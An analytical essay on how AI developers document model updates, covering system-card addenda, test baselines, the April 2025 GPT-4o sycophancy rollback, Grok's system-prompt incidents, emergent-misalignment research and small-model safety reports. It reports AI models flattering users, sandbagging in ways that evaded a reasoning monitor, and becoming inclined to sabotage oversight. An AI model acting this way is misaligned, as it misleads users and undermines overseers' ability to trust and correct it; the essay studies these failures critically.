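| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | Existing card, revised 9 May 2025 | New results | New results for some cyberattack tests, March results for the rest |
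| GPT-5.1 | Addendum, 12 November 2025 | New results | Conclusions without scores |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Full card, 18 November 2025 | New results | New results |
| GPT-5.2 | "Update" to the GPT-5 card, 11 December 2025 | New results | New results, including biology |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Full card, 5 February 2026 | New results | New results |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | Release note, 28 May 2026 | None | None |
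| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | Document titled "August Updates", 6 August 2026 | New results | New results, including biology |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Full card, 17 November 2026 | New results | New results |

A document's title is a poor guide to its contents. OpenAI presented its GPT-5.2 document as an update to an older card, but included new results on deception, invented facts, health advice, bias and laboratory biology. The August 2026 document also contains more than its title suggests. OpenAI reran four biology tests, and the new version of Sol passed the reference score for the High level on three. OpenAI kept the safeguards from July. It also reported that the new version did significantly worse than the model it replaced in simulated conversations about self-harm, although trials with real users showed no increase in bad answers.

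OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is much less detailed. Excluding tables, it has about 1,200 words, fewer than 100 of them about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI continued to treat the model as High for biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, OpenAI said that tests of "near-final checkpoints", which are copies of the model saved shortly before training ended, indicated that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching High. It did not name the tests or give any scores.

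OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) followed six days later. It is a full card for a coding model from the same series, with five biology tests and three cyberattack tests. It also reports that the ordinary GPT-5.1 scored highest of the models compared on the biology test about mistakes in laboratory procedures, if refusals count as failures. OpenAI therefore had that result within a week of the addendum at the latest, and published it in a document that readers interested in GPT-5.1 had no particular reason to open.

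There may be a good reason for the difference, since OpenAI expected its coding models to cross the High threshold for cyberattacks soon. But it was not consistent about coding models either. In December it documented GPT-5.2-Codex in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), although it described the model's cybersecurity skills as "significantly stronger". The next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, got its own card, although it scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the three cyberattack tests. Here the rating seems to have mattered more than the size of the gain, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks.

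Anthropic has moved from shorter documents to longer ones for incremental updates. It wrote an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4, but it wrote full cards for Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. *Model Cards*, a Free Systems project that turns these documents into trading cards, dates Opus 4.7 to April 2026, Opus 4.8 to May and Opus 5 to July. A developer can evidently write a full card for a small version change even when the next model is only weeks away.

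At Google, whether an updated model got its own model card seems to have depended on whether its name changed. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its name and shared a card with the March version, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received its own card in February 2026. A week before that, Google updated Deep Think without publishing a new card, and still described it as running on Gemini 3 Pro.

### The case for addenda

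An addendum makes most sense when a developer has trained an existing model a little further and kept the same safeguards. Most of the original card still applies, and repeating and checking its account of the training data, filters and monitoring would take time.

OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 is short enough that a reader can learn in ten minutes that GPT-5.1 Thinking was slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and that both versions of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse in tests of whether a model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence. Free Systems puts OpenAI's Astra card at 28,000 words, and the part on dangerous capabilities starts on page 71 of the original PDF. Many people who would read three pages about an update will not read 70, and even the specialists are tiring. Mowshowitz wrote "We have to stop meeting like this" at the start of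 his review of the GPT-6.2 card, which came out 75 days after Astra's.

Addenda can also be published faster than full reports. OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 addendum with the release, while Google's full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 84 days. But the addendum for the October 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model took 24 days.

### What an addendum can hide

The main objection to addenda is that readers often can't tell which tests the developer repeated. If an addendum has no section on health advice, the developer may have tested it and found no change, found a change and left it out, or not tested it at all.

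OpenAI included no health results in the addendum for GPT-5.1. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, it compared its recent models on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well they help clinicians. GPT-5.1 scored 48.0, down from 51.0 for GPT-5. GPT-5.1 also gave longer answers, and after OpenAI corrected for length, it scored 39.6 and GPT-5 scored 46.2. These figures may come from later snapshots than the ones OpenAI first released, and other health tests may show a smaller fall. But a hospital choosing between the two models in November 2025 would have wanted these results, and by the time OpenAI published them, it had removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT.

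On 24 April 2026, 134 days after publishing GPT-5.2's document, OpenAI added a section on whether an automated monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking. One of the two large falls in monitorability was in tests of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI inspected the cases that the monitor had missed and judged that they appeared to be genuine misses. In some, the model wrote that it should not use a hint about underperforming, but then became more likely to choose a wrong answer. It is good that OpenAI added the section, but readers of the December document could not have known that the subject was missing, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in the meantime.

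Addenda also accumulate. After the appendix of 22 September 2026 and the joint update of 7 October, OpenAI published a third document on GPT-6 Luna, which its *Deployment safety* page lists as "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update". Someone who wants to know how the current Luna behaves has to read three documents published over 37 days, one of them attached to a different model, and work out which results still hold.

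Google's revised card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lets readers easily see which results are new and which Google carried over. In the summary of dangerous-capability results, Google put the May version beside the March version and wrote "N/A" for the May version under biological and similar weapons, AI research, and deception. It also stated that, of its independent pre-release checks, it had repeated the one on child safety. "Not retested" would have been clearer than "N/A", which could mean that the test didn't apply.

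OpenAI could add a similar list to any addendum, naming every test in the older card and marking each as repeated, carried over or dropped. The list would take perhaps half a page, so the addendum would stay usefully short. It wouldn't show whether OpenAI was right to carry a result over, but outsiders could at least question the decision.

### How small updates add up

A numerical trigger for full tests can miss a large gain made in small steps if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the trigger is a 25% gain on some measure of dangerous skill, and the developer releases five updates, each scoring 10% higher than the last. None requires full tests, but the fifth scores 61% higher than the last fully tested version (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61).

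The developer can close this gap by comparing each update with the last version it fully tested. The starting score here is 100.

| Update | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33%, so full tests |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 21% |

The third update now requires full tests and becomes the new baseline. Smaller updates only delay the tests. If each update improves on the last by 5%, the fifth brings the total gain to 28% and triggers full tests. Whatever the size of the updates, the developer never releases a version 25% or more above the last one it fully tested.

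The choice of baseline also changes what a published comparison appears to show. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier versions of the same model. The new version did better than the August version on every test in the main set of conduct tests, but worse than the October version on four of them, including mental health. If OpenAI had published only the August comparison, readers would not have seen the declines since October, and the October comparison alone would have left out the improvement since August.

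OpenAI generally compares a new model with the latest version of an old one, so its baseline moves with every update. For the August 2026 version of Sol, OpenAI compared conduct with a June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and did not include the version described in its May card. If safety declined slightly between May and June and again by August, the published comparison would show only the second decline.

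In May 2025, Google compared the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same baseline, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. In its multilingual safety test, violations were down 2.14% from that baseline for the March version and 1.87% for the May version, so the May version did slightly worse than the one it replaced. The difference is probably too small to matter, but the shared baseline lets readers see it, and they could track it through later versions if Google kept using that baseline.

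A fixed baseline is harder to keep when the tests change. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the jailbreak questions that all its models already handled safely, so the scores can't be compared with those in the GPT-5.1 addendum. For GPT-5.6, it merged its hate and harassment tests and warned in the card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. These changes are reasonable because a test that every model passes provides little information. A developer can still preserve the comparison by keeping the last fully tested version and running it through each new test.

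However, comparing versions is not enough when a small gain takes a model past a danger threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. The two did equally well on professional hacking challenges. Any rule that required full documentation based on the size of the gain on these two tests would have treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a minor update. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model to pass the thresholds on all three cyberattack tests.

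The three-point difference on CVE-Bench may have decided this, since OpenAI uses that test to measure consistency, which it had found insufficient in GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex three attempts at each of 34 challenges, or 102 in all. If GPT-5.2-Codex had the same number, the difference is about three attempts, which could easily be luck. The third test, a simulated attack on a whole network, may also have contributed.

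OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold because it ran the full tests and compared the results with fixed scores as well as with the previous model's results. It would have missed this if it had reused the results for GPT-5.2-Codex because the new model was only a little better. Reusing earlier results is harder to justify the closer they are to a threshold. In November 2025, OpenAI had already written that it expected its models to cross this threshold in the near future.

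### Whether version numbers show the size of a change

A rule requiring a full card for each new whole-number version and an addendum for each new decimal version wouldn't work, because developers don't number their models consistently enough.

On HealthBench Professional, with OpenAI's correction for length, GPT-5.1 scored 6.6 points below GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 regained 6.3 of those points. GPT-5.4 scored only 2.2 points above GPT-5.2, despite skipping a version number, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.7 points above GPT-5.5. Another test would give a different pattern, which is another reason not to expect one number to summarise a change in many abilities.

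Some version numbers are skipped. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that there is no GPT-5.4 Instant and that readers should compare the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High for both cyberattacks and biology, so the release mattered more for safety than its name suggests.

A decimal step can also move a model into a higher risk category. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, it rated only Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. Eight weeks later it rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A rule that allowed an addendum for every decimal step would have allowed one for that release. OpenAI did write a full card for GPT-6.2, as it did for GPT-Live-1.1, but it wrote only an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

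A model can change substantially without getting a new version number. OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an updated version of its underlying reasoning model but kept 5.1 in the name, and its release notes list the same model under the heading "GPT-5-Codex-Max". From 6 August 2026, people who chose GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT got the August version, while those who chose it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still got the July version. OpenAI's document distinguishes the two by month. A release date lets readers match test results to the model that produced them, though it is harder to remember than a version number.

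## Behaviour change without capability gain: GPT-4o in April 2025

The triggers in company frameworks mostly depend on a model's capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in a way that changed how it responded to users, and the result was bad enough that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had advertised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, but the problem was the model's tone and behaviour towards users, and the company's rules did not require it to publish a safety document about that change.

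### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions in ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

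The version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI called the withdrawn version HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

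### How the reward changed

OpenAI makes these updates by further post-training. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

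Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training then strengthens flattery even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher.

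OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH reached a simpler conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI tested the update before release, and most of the results were good. Its automated tests generally looked fine, including those on behaviour. In A/B tests, where a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the A/B tests, like the new reward signal, used approval as a sign of quality, so a model trained to win approval would tend to do well on them whether or not it had become more useful.

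OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand, were less happy, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch harder to excuse.

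OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no sycophancy test that could have shown whether the testers were right. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and its testers' vague objection, and it chose the numbers. Willison (2025) welcomed the company's account, comparing it to a good report on a service outage, but thought this choice was OpenAI's biggest mistake.

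### Why no trigger applied

OpenAI reserved system cards for "big new launches" and severe-risk tests for "potentially frontier models". It treated the April release as routine, one of a series of updates to personality and helpfulness. By its count, it had made five major updates of that kind since May 2024.

The update went through safety tests, but the ones that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. A model that harms a well-meaning person by agreeing with them could get through all of these checks.

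The update also fell outside the other rules of the time. OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, ten days old when the rollout finished, covered gains in dangerous capabilities. The White House pledge covers new models, and OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o was nearly a year old if someone argued that the update was "significant" enough for the pledge to apply because the product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

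OpenAI gave users three sentences in its release notes, which described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. In August 2024, it had written that an earlier GPT-4o update was "not a new frontier-class model", and admitted that measuring and explaining changes in behaviour was still a research problem. That difficulty is real, but it is also a reason for caution about releasing such changes to everyone within two days.

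### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- let volunteers try some updates before everyone else
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations

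It did not promise a system card, or any published test results, for updates of this kind.

OpenAI quickly kept its promise about sycophancy tests. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 has a section on sycophancy, in which the new default model scored much better than GPT-4o. OpenAI also found that, in real conversations, the new model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

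Some users then complained that GPT-5 was too reserved. On 15 August, eight days after the launch, OpenAI made it warmer. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the same internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The April update had lacked a statement of this kind, though this one did not include a score. OpenAI also left the change out of its separate release notes on models, where a careful reader would probably look first.

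The new tests still had gaps. OpenAI later built tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people showing signs of delusion or mania. The 15 August version scored 0.507 out of 1 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on delusion or mania, while the 3 October version scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores exaggerate how often things went wrong in ordinary use. Even so, the August note could be accurate about sycophancy and still omit related problems that OpenAI did not yet have tests for.

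The October update also changed behaviour without improving the model's knowledge. Accuracy on a set of short factual questions went from 0.46 to 0.44. OpenAI did document this update in an addendum, though late. By November, it had made both new tests part of its standard review before release.

OpenAI disclosed less about later changes of tone. On 22 January 2026 it rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality "more conversational and better at adapting its tone contextually". OpenAI's two-sentence note on the change gave no sycophancy results or limitations, though it reminded users that they could choose another style. Altman described the next update, in February, as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

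| Update | What OpenAI published about behaviour | Known limitations in the release note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A description of "subtle changes" | None |
| Voice mode, 7 June 2025 | A description | Uneven tone and pitch, occasional stray sounds |
| ChatGPT search, 13 June 2025 | A description | Longer answers, stray reasoning, occasional mistakes |
| GPT-5 made warmer, August 2025 | A statement that sycophancy had not risen | None |
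| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | A description, then test scores in an addendum | None |
| GPT-5.2 Instant personality, January 2026 | A description | None |
| Three Instant updates to style, February to May 2026 | Descriptions | None |

OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce updates. Within weeks of making the promise, it listed limitations for voice and search, but it did not list them in its notes on personality changes, which the promise was about. Outsiders can't easily judge whether behaviour now blocks launches, because a blocked launch leaves no public trace. OpenAI's notes on models up to August 2026 record no second withdrawal for flattery, which is encouraging.

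The commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Small training changes with wide effects

Research since the April update suggests that narrow training quite often changes a model's behaviour in other areas, sometimes in ways that the usual tests don't detect. The update may therefore not have been an unlucky accident.

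The most striking evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training answers were secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes from the second comparison that the model must have picked up something about the intention behind the code, because the code itself was nearly identical in both cases.

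Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then trained copies of GPT-4o, each on one set of answers, and asked each copy 44 test questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

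Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. One copy was trained only on bad car maintenance advice, but when a user needed money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and developers are more likely to overlook the subtle ones. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model sees no examples of bad answers but scores higher for giving them. This is closer to what happened to GPT-4o in April, when its training used thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

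A trigger based on capability or compute would miss almost all of this. If each example were 500 tokens long, 6,000 examples would total 3 million tokens. That is less than one ten-millionth of the 40 trillion tokens a model might be pre-trained on.

It is less clear how far these results apply to a real update, because the researchers trained on bad data deliberately and OpenAI did not. Wang and colleagues found weaker effects in more realistic conditions. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, about 200 harmless examples removed it.

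Later papers disagree about how solid emergent misalignment is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a pattern of internal activity that the model already had before the harmful training. Blocking the pattern throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. These results suggest a real mechanism, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A rapid recovery in its experiments came largely from differences in answer length. Such sensitivity to small details gives developers a reason to test more updates, even if the underlying theory is wrong.

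A study of friendliness is closer to the changes OpenAI makes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the result and compared each with its original on questions about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

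Training itself didn't seem to make the models less reliable. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of them on the same conversations in a cold style, they stayed about as reliable as before or improved. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. A short safety document with only those results would not have shown the drop in reliability.

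The finding means that a developer can't infer from unchanged benchmarks that a new personality is only a matter of style. OpenAI seems to agree, at least in part, since *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes tone and conversational flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks". The finding doesn't mean that warmth always reduces accuracy. The five models date from 2024, and OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy when it made GPT-5 warmer.

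### Changing only the instructions: Grok

A developer can also change behaviour without any training, by editing the system prompt. OpenAI considers this a weaker tool than post-training. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found smaller and less consistent losses when they used a system prompt, rather than training, to make two models warm. The effect can still be severe, as it was with Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X.

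In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball salaries and cartoons. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made early on 14 May. According to The Decoder, xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier change in February. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock, CNBC Africa reported.

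Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had added a public instruction for Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI blamed a separate update to the surrounding code, which brought back some old instructions on the night of 7 July and was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the lines that the company identified. They included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo hateful posts instead of refusing.

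The instructions may not fully explain the problem. Elon Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix it through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). A prompt that is harmless with one model could be dangerous with another, so a developer has to test the two together.

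A definition of an update that covers only changes to the model's weights, as California's arguably does, misses changes made through the system prompt. Such a definition is hard to defend, because OpenAI used a system prompt for its emergency repair in April 2025 and again to change GPT-5.2's personality in January 2026. The January change was meant to help the model adapt its tone to the conversation, which is similar to one of the instructions that went wrong in Grok. There is no sign that the change caused harm, but the similarity is a good reason to want the test results.

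xAI's promise to publish its prompts helped somewhat. Anyone could read the new public instruction before the worst posts appeared. But reading an instruction doesn't tell people what a model will do with it, and the lines that xAI later blamed had come in through the code. xAI found them by changing the instructions and watching how the answers changed, an experiment it could have run before the update.

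### A full card, a short notice or better tests

A full system card would have been a poor remedy for the April update. OpenAI had made five major updates in under a year, so it would have had to write a card roughly every ten weeks and repeat biology and hacking tests for a model whose abilities had barely changed. The card also wouldn't have revealed much, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to put in it. At best, outsiders might have noticed the gap and asked why a test that Anthropic had built in 2022 was missing, but they could have asked that about any earlier card and apparently didn't.

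A short notice takes much less work, but its value depends on what the developer knows and is willing to disclose. The notice OpenAI published in April did not mention that some of its own testers thought the model felt wrong, which was the most useful thing it could have added. A company that has just overruled its testers is unlikely to disclose their concerns.

It would have helped most if OpenAI had run both the old and the new version through a fixed set of conversations in which a user is wrong, upset or seeking praise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a more careful form of this comparison. It measures how much fine-tuning changes a model on eight kinds of bad behaviour, compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and reports capability separately. Ordinary safety tests measure one model at one moment, so they can't separate what an update caused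 from what was already there.

Users may miss milder problems of this kind, although OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it to spot subtle changes in tone. They caught HH within two days in April because it was absurd. GG was milder, and it had been the default for about a month before Altman admitted that it too was overly flattering. A gradual drift towards agreement is harder to notice and pleasant while it lasts, and people in a fragile state may be the least able to report it.

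If testing stays private, though, the public still has to rely on a company to read its own results properly, as it did in April. The strongest arrangement would be for developers to run automated behaviour tests on every change to a widely used model's training or default instructions, and publish the scores in the release note beside the previous version's. OpenAI already has tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health, so this would add perhaps a few lines to a note it already writes. For a change to the system prompt, the developer could also publish the altered lines, as xAI did when it corrected Grok 4 on 15 July 2025. This let Willison (2025) identify the most relevant new sentence, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

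If the scores get markedly worse, or the update is meant to change how a model handles people in distress, the developer should write an addendum before release instead of a few lines. A full card would make sense only if the new behaviour undermined the old card's conclusions, for instance if a more compliant model had also become easier to persuade to help with a weapon.

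## Smaller, cheaper and distilled variants

People may use the smaller, cheaper versions of a flagship model without choosing to. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT switched users who reached a usage limit to a "mini" version. Only some small models have their own safety reports. The usual argument for documenting small models less is that they can't be more dangerous than a larger model the developer has already tested.

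### How developers make small models

The simplest method is a smaller training run. Training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. Training one with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 30 times as many.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in classic distillation the developer trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", ordinary text shows the student only that "Canberra" comes next, but a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%, so the student also learns that Sydney is the most plausible wrong answer. In a simpler form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it. This needs only the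 teacher's answers, so a company can do it with a competitor's model.

To prune a large model, the developer removes the parameters or layers that contribute least, then trains what remains to recover some of the lost ability.

Developers can combine these methods and seldom disclose which they used for a particular model. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5, its newest small model, but it lists the same for the much larger Opus 5.5, so outsiders can't tell from this whether Haiku was distilled from Opus.

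### How developers document them

| Small model | Date | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | No card |
| Mini and nano versions of GPT-5 | August 2025 | Mainly an appendix to the GPT-5 card |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Its own card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Its own card |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Appendix to the Astra card, then an update and an addendum |
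| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Its own card |

GPT-4.1 mini and nano had the weakest documentation. Neither they nor the larger GPT-4.1 had a system card, so even a customer who accepted that the larger model's assessment covered the smaller ones would have had none to read.

OpenAI published the "standard safety evaluation results" for three smaller versions of GPT-5 in an appendix, which covers forbidden requests, jailbreaks and images. The company reported sycophancy and deception scores only for larger models.

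Anthropic described Haiku 4.5 as "not a frontier model", the same words OpenAI had used for GPT-4.1, but published a 39-page card for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives that status as a reason for less testing. The company ran only automated tests for dangerous capabilities, without trials involving human participants or sessions with expert attackers. It also skipped government testing before release and an examination of the model's internal workings. The card lists all these omissions, so readers who think Anthropic skipped too much can dispute specific ones.

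Google has issued separate cards for its Flash models and for the even smaller Flash-Lite. Free Systems has entries for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February. Google's next flagship was still delayed, and when a small model comes out first, its card can't rely on the card of a larger model from the same generation.

It can be unclear whether a variant is a separate model. Soon after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz concluded that Spark "does seem like it is a distinct model" because it had lower benchmark scores and a context window of only 128,000 tokens. Readers who have to infer this from speed and scores can't know how much of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card applies to Spark.

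### When the larger model's results are enough

Inferring a smaller model's safety from a larger one's works best for dangerous capabilities. Helping with a weapon or breaking into a network takes knowledge and skill, and large models generally have more of both. If a large model stays below a danger threshold, its smaller variants should too. Anthropic used this argument to conclude that Haiku 5.5 had not crossed the higher threshold for accelerating AI research, since Opus 5.5 had not crossed it and Haiku was much less capable.

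Scores for cyberattacks fit this reasoning well. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results on a test of multi-stage attacks, with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges, the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 3.3%.

A larger model's capabilities set a useful upper limit for a smaller one only if that limit is low enough to justify lighter safeguards. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, its two latest larger models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both had the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. Haiku was weaker than both, but that could not show that it was safe with lighter safeguards, so Anthropic had to test it. It compared Haiku mainly with an older model, Sonnet 4, because that model already had the lighter safeguards. Haiku scored lower than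 Sonnet 4 on three of five biology evaluations and solved 15 of 32 hacking challenges, compared with Sonnet 4's 22. Anthropic decided that the lighter safeguards were enough.

A developer can avoid this problem by giving the small model the same safeguards as the large one. For example, OpenAI used the same automated biology filters on conversations with the mini and full versions of GPT-5's reasoning model.

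Smaller models sometimes outscore larger ones. One of the biology evaluations measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks suppliers make on orders. On one of its five criteria, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 and the larger Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42. A year later, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use its predictions to design new ones. A few reversals are to be expected across so many tests, and neither of these changed Anthropic's conclusion. They are still a good reason to run the cheap automated tests on the small model instead of assuming its size limits its capabilities.

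Price complicates the comparison too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives a price of $2 per million input tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, so an attacker could make about 20 attempts with Haiku for the price of one with Sonnet. If the cyberattack challenges were all equally hard and the attempts were independent, Haiku's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts would be

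1 − 0.967^20 ≈ 49%

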